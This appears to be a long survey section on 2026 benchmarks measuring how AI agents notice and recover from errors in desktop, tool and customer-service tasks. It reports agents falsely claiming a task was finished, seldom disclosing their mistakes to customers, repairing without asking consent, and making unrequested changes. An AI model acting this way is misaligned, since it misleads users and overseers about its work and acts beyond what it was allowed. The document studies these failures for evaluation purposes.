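On a desktop, an agent's error is often a wrong click that leaves the computer in the wrong state. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, created such states on purpose. They took successful runs from OSWorld and a similar Windows benchmark, and kept those that succeeded again in three replays. They replayed each run to a chosen step, then told a copy of the same model to disrupt the task for one or more steps. The agent under test then took over with its ordinary instructions.

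To pass, the agent had to return the computer to its state before the disturbance. The screen had to look almost exactly as it had before, and the task had to succeed when the test replayed the rest of the original run from where the agent had stopped. The replay can expose hidden damage, such as a changed settings file, that a screenshot would miss.

When the agents had at most two steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state in 27% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 18%. With up to ten steps, these rates fell to 6% and 5%. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents lack both the habit and the ability to recover without being told to, and that extra steps don't help.

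The drop suggests that the rates may be low for another reason. Agents may undo a wrong click and then carry on with the task, so they have moved past the earlier state by the time the test checks. With more steps, they get further past it. The test would count this as a failure, although the user would be pleased. Duan and colleagues, by contrast, count any valid path forward as recovery. The test's low rates therefore show that agents seldom return to the earlier state and stay there, but agents may recover more often than that.

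Telling agents to restore the earlier state and showing them a screenshot of it raised their success rate by an average of 18 points across both benchmarks. The gain was smallest for models trained specifically to operate computers. Bang and colleagues suspect that these models had learned from runs in which the agent never goes back to an earlier state.

Restoring the earlier state made little difference to whether agents finished their tasks. With an added error detector and recovery phase, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on OSWorld rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while the rate for EvoCUA-32B, a specialised model, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure is an average of two runs, and the changes are about as large as the variation between runs. The fall could still be real, because a failed repair can leave the agent worse off. In one case, the recovery phase left a terminal window covering the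 font menu, and the agent continued as if the menu were still open.

### Tools that change for good

Software also changes over time as companies add and remove functions. In *The World Won't Stay Still* (March 2026), Li, Xie and colleagues built 50 update histories for an online shop, each starting from the same 51 tools. The first update adds new functions, the second adds shortcuts that replace several calls with one, and the third removes some tools. The removals happen between runs, so the agent doesn't lose a tool halfway through a task.

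GPT-5 completed 56% of the stages of its tasks in the original shop, 65% after the first update, 77% after the second and 45% after the third, which removed tools. Its tool calls per task rose from 8.1 in the original shop to 20.6 after the removals, which Li and colleagues attribute to repeated attempts to use the removed tools. Claude Opus 4.5 also did worse after the removals, completing 37% of stages, down from 49% in the original shop, but it made slightly fewer calls than before. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the five models that did not fall below its original score.

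These comparisons are less controlled than UndoBench's pairs. Li and colleagues generated new tasks for each version of the shop, so some of the drop may come from different tasks. A cleaner test would use the same task before and after the removal, and the task would be one the agent could still complete with the remaining tools.

Some agents also received a record of their earlier work in the shop, in full or as a summary. Most then made fewer tool calls but completed no more of their tasks, and some completed fewer. A record of what used to work can mislead an agent once the tools have changed.

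### Do injected faults resemble an agent's own errors?

An injected error message makes the problem visible to the agent, but many of an agent's own errors produce no message. In *Hell or High Water*, the agent only has to find another function, while in the roaming case it would first have to question its own choice of line. An agent could be good at finding alternatives and bad at questioning its own choices.

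Silent faults partly address this objection. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gives the example of a tool that cuts off part of a result without an error message. But the fault still comes from the tool, so an agent that learns to distrust its tools may check their results more carefully without ever questioning its own decisions.

Some tests come closer by changing what the agent does rather than what it gets back, though the agent still doesn't choose the wrong action itself. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaces an argument in a tool call with a valid but wrong one, and compares the run with a clean run of the same task. In the roaming case, the test would swap in the number of the other line. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) simulates faults in the hardware that runs the model, which corrupt the model's own output.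 Qwen3.6-27B still completed 24.4% of its tasks after a malformed tool call, but none after it got stuck repeating a single token.

*DataTrace* (2026) offers a rare direct comparison of injected and real faults, although its agents only had to find the cause of a problem in a data pipeline, not repair it. Almost all the real faults were mistakes in the pipeline's logic that produced no error message, and none were of the same type as an injected fault. Three models ranked in the same order on both sets, but the two better ones scored much higher on the real faults. GPT-5 found the cause of 43% of the injected faults and 70% of the real ones, GPT-5 mini 19% and 45%, and GPT-4o mini 11% and 10%. The matching order is weak evidence that injected faults rank agents correctly, because there were only three models and they differed greatly in strength. A score on injected faults is clearly not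 a reliable estimate of the score on real ones.

Injection is still valuable for the control it gives testers. Every agent faces the same problem at the same point, which ordinary runs cannot ensure. The tester also knows exactly what went wrong and can move the fault by a single step to see what changes. Moving the fault showed how much recovery from a lost confirmation depends on the payment service, more clearly than any number of ordinary runs would have. To get similar control when studying an agent's own errors, testers can start different agents from the same checkpoint.

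## Tests that start from an agent's failed attempt

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to order a trophy for every award category in a document. The document listed ten categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies. A takeover test starts new runs from a failed run like this one.

The tester collects failed runs and finds the step that caused each failure, in this case the miscount. A program then replays the run to a checkpoint at or after that step, and the agent under test continues from there with no warning that anything is wrong. An agent that takes over right after the miscount only has to recount before it orders, but one that takes over after the purchase has to notice that the finished order is one trophy short.

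### Taking over a weaker model's failures

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a simple version of the method. Letta, a company that builds long-lived agents, had GPT-4o mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the runs that failed, without looking for the step that caused each failure. Five stronger models then took over what those runs had left behind.

The five models averaged 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start and 11.2% when taking over from a failed attempt. The ranking changed too. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best clean-start score, 34.8%, but came third after takeover, while GPT-5 scored 20.2% from a clean start and came first after takeover. *Recovery-Bench*, the conference version, treats this as evidence that recovery is a separate ability from solving tasks. That may be right, but five models are too few to establish it.

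The drop from 26.3% to 11.2% also overstates the harm done by the failed attempts, because the second figure covers only tasks that GPT-4o mini failed, which will be harder on average. If, for example, GPT-4o mini had solved 10% of the tasks and the stronger models could solve all of those, the stronger models' clean-start average on the remaining tasks would be about 18%.

All five models are now far behind the best. By July 2026, several entries on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later set of tasks, had scored above 75% from a clean start. Letta's success rates are therefore a poor guide to current agents, but its experiment on what the new agent inherits is still useful.

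### How a leftover history can mislead

Letta gave the models three versions of the same failed attempts. The first provided the broken environment with no information about what had happened, the second added a summary of the earlier actions, and the third included the full list of actions. Scores were well below the clean-start level with the broken environment alone, lower with the summary, and lowest with the full list. Because the failed attempts were the same, differences in task difficulty can't explain the gaps in scores between the three versions.

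The history shows which files the earlier agent changed, but it also contains that agent's wrong assumptions and abandoned plans, and the new agent may build on them. Letta calls this context pollution.

Agents may also repeat a mistake partly because they copy it from their history. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six small models were to write a tool call before it failed, and again once the call and its error message were in their history. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 6% to 54%. Most of the increase came from the text of the call rather than the error message, since a neutral reply in place of the message had nearly the same effect. Replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats more common, because it returned the model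 to the situation that had produced the mistake.

The largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters, so the effect may be much weaker in current agents. In METR's sample of failed runs, o1 repeated failed actions far less often than GPT-4 did, which is consistent with a weaker effect.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) extends the simple formula for an agent that repairs none of its errors. The error rate per tool call is ε₀ on a first attempt and a higher rate, ε₁, when a failed attempt is still in the context. Gumaan reports that fitting this model to results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, gave an ε₁ about 7.1 times as high as ε₀. At that ratio, if ε₀ is 1%, an agent would succeed at a 20-call task 82% of the time on a first attempt, but only 23% of the time with a failed attempt in the context. However, agents retry only the tasks they failed, which tend to be harder,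 so task difficulty could account for part of the ratio.

### When the history comes from a stronger model

Letta's models all took over from a weaker one. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested handoffs from weaker to stronger models and from stronger to weaker on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. One model started each task and the other took over partway, with the edited files left in place. The switch came at a preset step whether or not the first model was in trouble, so not all of these runs were failing.

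| First model → second model | First model alone | Second model alone | Full history | Summary by first model | No history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Luna → Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.7 → Haiku 4.5 | 75.8% | 54.6% | 65.6% | 66.8% | 60.9% |
| Sol → Luna | 85.8% | 63.6% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 75.4% |

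Each row covers only tasks that lasted long enough for the switch to happen, so a model's score alone differs between rows.

The weaker model's history hurt the stronger models' performance, while the stronger model's history helped the weaker models. A history therefore helps when it records better work than the new agent would have done, but a takeover test built from failures will mostly contain histories of work that is no better.

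The table also gives a rough estimate of how much of the harm comes from the history and how much from the files. Sol scored 16.2 points below its own level when it inherited Luna's files and full history, but only 4.0 points below with the files alone, so removing the history eliminated about three quarters of its loss. For Opus the losses were 10.0 and 6.8 points, so most of its loss remained. This estimate is less certain because the conditions also differed in another way. Models without the history were told that another agent had worked on the task, which may have made them check the files more carefully. Models with the full history got no sign that the work wasn't their own.

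Sometimes starting again is better than trying to recover. Continuing Haiku's work with its full history cost an average of $1.61 per task. Discarding that work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90, including the cost of the discarded work, and solved more tasks. For the GPT pair, continuing was cheaper than starting again but solved fewer tasks. Starting again is practical for code because a developer can easily discard changes to a repository, but a customer service agent can't discard a payment that has already gone through.

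### Locating errors that stay hidden

To study errors in longer tasks, Hu and colleagues built workflows for a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, including mail, banking and shopping. They joined shorter tasks so that the result of one became an input to the next. The median workflow combines three shorter tasks and has 22 operations.

Before any agent attempts a workflow, a program carries it out correctly and records the right value at every operation. These reference values make it possible to trace a failure to its cause. In the trophy task, the reference count is ten, so the agent first goes wrong when it counts nine. The order quantity is also wrong, but only because it depends on the count. Hu and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest action that the agent never undid and before which it could still have solved the task. People checked each cause and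 repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so every history contained a single root cause.

Six agents failed 619 times on 100 workflows. Hu and colleagues used these failures to make 2,250 starting states at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps after the root cause. They left out a state if the original run had already ended or the error had already become obvious.

The median delay between the root cause and the first clear evidence of it was 17 steps. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order but failed to open the order history at step 3. The error became clear only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. In 60% of the failures where the first clear evidence was tied to a specific step, it appeared at the last step, so the delay partly measures how long agents kept working before they stopped with a wrong result.

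Only 19% of the root causes were execution errors, such as clicking the wrong button. Planning and perception errors accounted for 57%, and in most of the rest the agent stopped too early or ran out of steps. A test that only introduces wrong clicks would miss most of these causes.

### What happened when agents resumed their own failures

Each agent resumed its own failed runs, with up to 100 more steps and no warning. A judge model read the agent's early reasoning to decide whether the agent had recognised a problem in the earlier work. The table shows the share of errors noticed and the share of tasks completed in at least one of three tries, by the number of steps since the root cause.

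| Agent | Measure | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Noticed | 20.1% | 26.7% | 32.3% | 28.6% | 16.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed | 20.1% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 20.1% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Noticed | 18.9% | 44.0% | 39.1% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Completed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | Noticed | 13.9% | 7.8% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
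| Kimi-K3 | Completed | 11.6% | 8.6% | 7.4% | 11.8% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | Noticed | 24.7% | 28.3% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 32.7% | 21.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | Completed | 6.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% |

The other two agents, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B, never completed more than 1.2% of the tasks. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors or completed more than 25.5% of the tasks at any point.

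The figures for the strongest agents come from very few cases. GPT-5.5 failed so rarely that it supplied only 69 of the 2,250 states, about a dozen for each column, and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied 139. Claude's drop from 7.7% to zero may be a difference of one success. The completion rates are probably a little low, because the judge model passed only 18.8% of the 80 tasks that people also graded, while the people passed 25.0%.

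Noticing the error made little difference. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of individual runs succeeded when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Hu and colleagues found that agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or fixed only some of the consequences. In the trophy task, an agent might correct the count in its notes without changing the order.

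That comparison may count an agent as unaware when it noticed an error late or didn't mention it. The errors that are easiest to notice may also have done the most damage. The two success rates must come from a looser standard than the completion rates in the table. Even using every agent's best column, completion in three tries averages only 10.8%, and an agent can't succeed more often in one try than in three. Hu and colleagues scored the individual runs with a final verifier, which may have been more lenient than the judge model. The 3.4-point gap is therefore more informative than either rate.

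### When the cause drops out of view

The agents could see only their 20 most recent steps, so the screenshot of the root cause was at the edge of that window after 20 steps and gone after 25. Completion fell between 20 and 25 steps for all four agents in the table. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors at 25 steps than at 20, while Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B noticed fewer.

Hu and colleagues suggest that as the work goes on, an error's effects become easier to see but its cause becomes harder to find. An agent on the order page can see nine trophies, but the document with ten categories may no longer be in its history. To fix the order, it would have to suspect that the number was wrong and reopen the document.

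The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The numbers are small, and the two columns contain different sets of failures. There are 273 states at 20 steps and 231 at 25, because some runs had ended or their errors had become obvious in between. It would be better to compare only failures that have a state at both points, or to restore the missing screenshot to the agent's history at 25 steps and check whether completion rises.

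### Takeover on shorter tasks

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a similar test, GUI-RobustEval, from failed OSWorld runs by 12 agents. In each of its 1,216 cases, the tested agent takes over a failed run at a point 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps after the error that caused the failure. Human experts located these errors, and a judge model decided whether the agent recognised the error as soon as it took over.

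Success fell quickly even over these short distances. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of the tasks when it started one step after the cause and 33.5% when it started five steps after. GPT-5.1 fell from 16.5% to 11.2%. Bu and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing damage and the misleading history. Scores at zero steps are higher still, but it isn't clear that the agents faced an error there, because Bu and colleagues describe that starting point both as just after the root cause and as an error-free history.

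GPT-5.1 noticed 34% of the errors on its own, and almost the same share when a second model, Jedi-7B, turned its plans into clicks. But when starting five steps after the cause of the error, the pair completed 29.1% of the tasks, compared with 11.2% for GPT-5.1 alone. Much of GPT-5.1's poor recovery therefore came from trouble operating the computer, which would also have hurt it on a task with no error.

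The type of error mattered at least as much as the distance. Five strong agents completed an average of 43% of the tasks after clicking the wrong button or menu item, but only 13% after working on the wrong file or range of cells. A wrong click is often visible on the next screen, while work on the wrong file can look normal.

### Why failed runs are hard cases

In CUA-Recovery, GPT-5.5 completed 85.0% of the source tasks from a clean start but at most 25.5% after taking over from a failed attempt. The gap exists partly because the takeover tests use longer workflows built from those tasks. Some gap would appear even on the same tasks, because the test includes only runs that failed.

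Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at the easy ones and 10% of its attempts at the hard ones. The agent succeeds half the time overall, and 90% of its failures are on hard tasks. If it restarted every failed task from scratch, with no damage or misleading history from the first attempt, it would succeed on only 18% of them. A tester who compared this 18% with the original 50% would wrongly conclude that the agent recovers poorly from errors, when the rate fell only because the failed tasks were mostly hard ones.

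Results from resuming a failed attempt should be compared with results from a fresh start on the same tasks. Bang and colleagues did this with OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed. The agent either started over or resumed its failed run from a point before the error, with up to five tries. Resuming worked better, most clearly when the agent had only a few tries, because it kept the correct work from before the error. This shows how much an agent could gain by undoing its error perfectly, but not whether it can do so itself.

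Tests built from failed runs also leave out most of the errors that agents repair. If an agent makes ten errors, fixes nine, and fails because of the tenth, only the tenth becomes a takeover case. In Duan and colleagues' ordinary desktop runs, agents repaired more than half of their errors. An agent could therefore complete 20% of the cases in a takeover test and still recover from most of its errors.

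### Whose mistakes the agent inherits

Letta tested every model on another model's failures, while Hu and colleagues tested each agent on its own. An agent may notice another agent's mistakes more easily than its own. GPT-5 probably wouldn't have made many of GPT-4o mini's errors, and Liu and colleagues found that models were worse at detecting errors in their own tool use than in dialogues between others.

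However, the new agent may lack knowledge that the first one had. *Handoff Debt* (2026) uses its title to name the extra work an agent must do when it takes over a task with too little information about what came before. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared a single agent that kept its own memory over repeated attempts with a chain of agents that handed the task over to one another. The single agent scored higher with all four models tested, by 0.44 to 0.67 marks out of 5. The gap was smallest for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model.

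Testing each agent on its own failures avoids this problem but makes agents hard to compare. Kimi-K3 noticed 8% to 19% of its errors and OpenCUA-72B noticed 14% to 26%, although Kimi-K3 is by far the better agent from a clean start. OpenCUA-72B may be better at noticing mistakes, or Kimi-K3 may make fewer obvious ones. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) gives every receiving model the same history at the same point, which is fairer for ranking them but makes them continue work that isn't their own.

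Testing every agent on every agent's failures would show whether Kimi-K3's errors are hard to notice, in which case other agents would miss them too, or whether the weakness is Kimi-K3's own. Hu and colleagues ran one such comparison, with a smaller model that they had trained on successful recoveries. Starting right after the root cause, the smaller model noticed 25.0% of Kimi-K3's errors, while Kimi-K3 noticed 13.9%. At least some of the errors that Kimi-K3 missed could therefore be noticed by another agent.

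## The same error with different amounts of help

An agent that takes over a task containing an error and fails to recover may have missed the error, failed to trace it to an earlier action, or not known how to undo it. To find out which, a tester can restart the agent from the same error several times and give it a little more help each time. If the agent fails alone but recovers when told that something is wrong, its problem was that it hadn't noticed the error.

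In November 2026, Dokme and colleagues published SecondChance, which applies this method to 129 checkpoints, each taken immediately after an error. Twelve models continued from these checkpoints at each of four levels of help, for a total of 5,760 continuations. Ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ran on all 129 checkpoints, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini, ran on 75.

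### Where the errors came from

The ten open-weight models had first made 4,568 ordinary attempts at tasks in τ²-bench, BFCL and AppWorld. A program flagged 1,886 possible errors in these attempts, such as a setting moved away from its reference value or a database row that nobody had requested. Dokme and colleagues sorted these into 55 groups by environment, error type and model size, then drew from the groups in turn so that common errors would not dominate the sample. They got 38 checkpoints from τ²-bench, 37 from BFCL and 54 from AppWorld.

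They also drew errors from attempts that passed, which takeover tests built from failed runs leave out. But in τ²-bench only 28 of the 298 attempts passed, so most of the checkpoints there probably still come from failed attempts.

Before any model resumed a run, Dokme and colleagues tried to establish whether each error could be fixed. They proved that 57 errors were fixable by carrying out a fix from the checkpoint. For 15 others, they proved that no permitted sequence of operations could restore the correct state, as with the stock order that the trading software can cancel but not delete. They labelled the remaining 57 unknown, because failing to find a fix doesn't prove that none exists. The agents later corrected only four of the unknown errors and, as expected, none of the impossible ones.

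For 30 of the BFCL errors, they also checked whether a fix was still possible at later points in the original run. In nine runs, the wrong call made the damage permanent. In 14, a fix was still possible when the run ended, and in the other seven they couldn't tell. They found no run in which the error became unfixable between the wrong call and the end. The annotators of Terminal-Bench runs had often placed the point of no return several steps after the error, but they judged this only in hindsight.

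### One checkpoint, four levels of help

In the example of the agent that turned on roaming for the wrong line, every continuation starts from the same account settings and conversation, and the simulated customer replies to whatever the agent writes next.

With no help, the agent sees only the history, which ends with the tool's success message. It has to detect the error, trace it, work out a repair, carry it out and finish the job. The notice adds one sentence: "Note: an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake." The agent no longer has to detect that something is wrong, but it still has to find the mistake in a long conversation.

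The location consists of the call to enable_roaming, its arguments, and its position, for example message 50. The agent now knows which call was wrong but not why, so it has to compare the line number in the call with the line the customer is using.

The plan explains the error and how to repair it. Here, it would tell the agent to inform the customer of the mistake, ask for her agreement and turn roaming back off on the wrong line. The agent still has to carry this out and get her data working. Plans use only what the agent could learn from the history, the tools and the company's policy, so they never include a value that appears only in the task's reference solution. If the error can't be fixed, the plan states this and explains how to disclose the error, limit the damage and handle the rest of the task.

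Of the 18 fixable τ²-bench errors, 17 were of this type, with the right action applied to the wrong line or account. Eleven of the 12 models corrected no τ²-bench errors until they were given the plan. GPT-6.1-sol corrected 9 of the 38 errors without help, 11 with the notice, 14 with the location and 16 with the plan.

### What the help changed

The table shows the share of runs that ended in complete recovery at each level of help. The last column shows the share in which the agent corrected the error when it had a plan, whether or not it met the other conditions.

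| Model | No help | Notice | Location | Plan | Corrected with plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 16% | 15% | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 4% | 3% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1% | 4% | 2% | 9% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| All 12 models | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 11% |

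The OpenAI models did not run in AppWorld, but this doesn't explain GPT-6.1-sol's lead. In the other two environments, GPT-6.1-sol completed 27% of recoveries with a plan, compared with about 14% for Gemma-4-31B.

These rates include errors that nobody can fix. On the 37 errors in τ²-bench and BFCL with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries with a plan, and half of the models completed fewer than 10%. Recovery rates also varied with the type of error. In AppWorld, agents with a plan removed an unwanted record in 11 of 40 runs where the record was outside the task's own tables, but restored a deleted record in only 2 of 60.

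Across all models, agents corrected 28 errors in 1,437 runs without help, 33 with the notice, 33 with the location and 151 with the plan. The notice can have little effect even when agents miss most of their errors, if they can rarely work out a repair. Suppose an agent notices 30% of its errors and can work out a repair for 5% of those it knows about. Alone it repairs 1.5% of all its errors, and a perfect notice raises that only to 5%. Desktop agents show the same weakness. In tests by Hu and colleagues, noticing an error raised their success rate by only about 3 points.

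GPT-6.1-sol's rate is nearly constant over the first three columns, but its results in τ²-bench and BFCL moved in opposite directions. In τ²-bench, its complete recoveries rose from 8 without help to 9 with the notice and 11 with the location. In BFCL, they fell from 4 to 2 and then 1. These counts come from one run per checkpoint, but BFCL recoveries also fell when Dokme and colleagues ran each fixable error three times. One possible reason for the fall is that BFCL's user messages follow a script, so an agent that stops to ask about the mistake gets no useful answer.

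### Why knowing the location was not enough

Earlier work on written reasoning had suggested that knowing the error's location would help a lot. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested this on step-by-step answers by PaLM 2, a Google model. With the known position of the first mistake, PaLM 2 corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the type of problem. With a randomly chosen position, it corrected 5% to 22%.

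But their program did much of the work that an agent has to do itself. It deleted the wrong step and everything after it, had the model write up to eight new versions of that step, and continued from one that differed from the original. An agent in SecondChance has to decide to go back, and deleting text would not undo the changes its mistake made to the database.

Models may also fail to act on information they have. An earlier study, *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026), measured how much a model's next choice depends on the old and new statements after a user changes a request. Four turns after the change, four of the eight models depended more on the old statement, and the other four showed no clear difference. Similarly, an agent might read that its roaming call was wrong but keep treating the line in that call as the customer's. This is only an analogy, because the study was about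 users' changes of mind rather than agents' mistakes.

Specific instructions also help with some announced faults. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), when agents lacked a permission and the error message gave only the cause, they stopped without fixing the problem in at least 89% of trials. When the message named the login tool, they recovered in 53%. Agents that had used a wrong unit or format recovered in about 80% of trials regardless of the message, probably because the fix was obvious.

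SecondChance tried only one sentence as its notice, and another form might have worked better. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave open models identically worded notes about failed tool calls but varied where the notes appeared in the conversation. When the call could not succeed and the agent should have stopped, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 2% of cases if the note replaced the record of the failed call, and in 100% if the record stayed and the note followed in a new user message. Those failures were announced, so the placement of a note may have a different effect on silent errors.

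### Repairing the error and finishing the task

Dokme and colleagues scored correction, task success and complete recovery separately. The table shows how many runs achieved each, with all models combined.

| Environment | Help | Runs | Task passed | Error corrected | Complete recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench | None | 455 | 36 | 9 | 8 |
| τ²-bench | Plan | 455 | 37 | 54 | 17 |
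| BFCL | None | 444 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| BFCL | Plan | 444 | 37 | 72 | 37 |
| AppWorld | None | 538 | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| AppWorld | Plan | 538 | 32 | 25 | 18 |

In τ²-bench, the plan raised the number of corrected errors from 9 to 54 but the number of passes only from 36 to 37, so task success alone would show almost no benefit. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B corrected no errors at the first three levels of help, yet it passed 17 or 18 of its 38 τ²-bench tasks at each level. A model can pass without correcting the error because the telecom tasks by Barres and colleagues check only that the customer's problem is solved.

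AppWorld has the same problem. Across all four levels of help, 84 runs passed their task, but 40 of them left the original error in place. AppWorld's tests are meant to catch unwanted changes, so either they miss some damage or the screening program labelled some harmless changes as errors.

Counting only corrections would overstate recovery. When given a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten τ²-bench errors but completed no recovery, because it never met the customer's goal. In the roaming case, that would mean turning roaming off on the wrong line but still leaving the customer without data.

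In BFCL, the number of passed tasks always equals the number of complete recoveries. Its checker compares the whole state with the reference at every turn, so a run with an uncorrected error can't pass. Even in BFCL, 35 of the 72 runs that corrected the error with a plan failed to finish the task.

To find out how much of this came from the tasks themselves, Dokme and colleagues gave ten open-weight models even more help on 18 fixable BFCL errors, with 180 runs at each level of help.

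| Help | Error corrected | Complete recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 |
| Plan | 48 | 27 |
| Plan with the exact calls to make | 74 | 33 |
| Error already corrected by the test | 163 | 83 |

Even when shown the exact calls, the models corrected fewer than half of the errors. When the test had already made the repair, they finished only 83 of the 180 tasks. The same models had passed 64 of 180 from a clean start, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of these failures would therefore probably have happened even without an error to repair.

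### Corrections undone and the cost of recovery

In the last row of that table, 163 runs ended with the error corrected. In the other 17, the agent undid the test's repair and didn't restore it. Agents sometimes undid their own repairs too. With a plan, this happened in 13 of the 84 BFCL runs in which an agent had corrected the error at some point, 4 of 58 in τ²-bench and 1 of 26 in AppWorld. In the ten of those 13 BFCL runs that used open-weight models, the agent had done something the user hadn't requested. A test that stopped at the moment of repair would have counted all 18 runs as corrected.

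Dokme and colleagues measure how many model calls a complete recovery takes by dividing the total calls over all attempts by the number of complete recoveries. On the fixable τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a plan, GPT-6.1-sol used 21 calls per complete recovery and Llama-3.3-70B used 415. Both models made around 11 calls per attempt. Llama's figure is so much higher because it succeeded in only one of 37 attempts.

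### Whether agents told the user

On the fixable τ²-bench errors, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan. No other model did so in more than 6%, although two thirds of those runs included the notice or the location. With a plan, six models disclosed the error in more than 60% of runs, but some then did little to correct it. The small model gpt-oss-20b disclosed 61% of the errors and corrected none. In 26% of its runs, it left the error uncorrected and made another change to the affected line or account, such as buying data for the wrong line.

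Dokme and colleagues chose to let the agent make the repair without asking first, and this choice changes what their results suggest about the effect of help. The table shows how many of GPT-6.1-sol's 54 runs on the fixable τ²-bench errors (three per error) counted as complete under their rule and under the stricter one.

| Rule | No help | Notice | Location | Plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
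| Tell the user before or after | 20 | 27 | 32 | 44 |
| Tell the user and get agreement first | 9 | 7 | 2 | 43 |

Under their rule, each added step of help produces more recoveries. Under the stricter rule, the notice and the location produce fewer, because an agent that knew where the error was usually fixed it at once and told the customer afterwards. The plan includes an instruction to ask, so its 43 recoveries are weak evidence of whether GPT-6.1-sol would ask by itself. Asking also took time. In the main study, the model's complete τ²-bench recoveries took a median of 15 calls with a plan and 11 without one.

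A language model judged what the agents had told the customer. Two of the researchers independently reviewed ten conversations and agreed with all 60 of its answers on consent, disclosure before the repair and related questions. They didn't check the separate measure behind the 74% and 61% figures by hand.

### Which agents and errors the rates cover

The main study ran each model once per checkpoint and level of help, so a difference of one or two recoveries could be due to chance. In the three-run repeats, the levels of help ranked in the same order for GPT-6.1-sol in τ²-bench, but the repeats cover only 37 checkpoints. Of these, 18 are from τ²-bench, and they come from 14 telecom tasks.

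Most of the fixable errors are also simple, involving a single field or effect, while 26 of the AppWorld errors had several effects and no known fix. The screening program finds only errors that change the state, so it would miss an agent that gave a customer wrong information. The open-weight models made all the errors, so the OpenAI models were never tested on noticing their own, which may be harder.

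The choice of models probably lowers the rates. The study includes no Claude or Gemini models, and no hosted model ran in AppWorld. GPT-6.1-sol ran with low reasoning effort, and the Qwen3 models ran with thinking turned off. In the repeated τ²-bench runs without help, GPT-5.5 passed 36 of 54 tasks but corrected no errors, while GPT-6.1-sol corrected 27, so newer models may do much better.

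## Recovery in chat sessions with a user

A user can help an agent recover in ways that a tool cannot. The customer abroad can write back that she still has no data, even though the agent received a success message. She can say which of her two phones she has with her, which the account record may not show. She can also refuse to let the agent change the other line again. If she believes the agent when it writes that everything is fixed, recovery becomes less likely, because she stops looking for the problem.

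### A session in τ²-bench

Barres and colleagues published a complete session from their telecom tasks. GPT-4.1 plays the user, John Smith, whose phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. Its private instructions contain his name, his number and the reason for the call, but not the causes. GPT-4.1 must also follow the agent's suggestions, express mild frustration after the first one that fails, and consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal.

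The agent looks up the account and asks whether airplane mode is on and whether the phone shows any signal. The simulated user calls a tool that reads the phone's network status. The result shows that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid, but the agent sees only the user's next message, which doesn't mention the SIM card. So the agent asks the user to turn off airplane mode and check whether service returns. The user reports still having no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and has the user take it out and put it back. The signal returns and the user ends the conversation.

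The agent made no error here, but its first repair was incomplete. It had asked the user to check the result. If it had ended the chat after the first repair, the phone would still have had no service, and the task would have failed.

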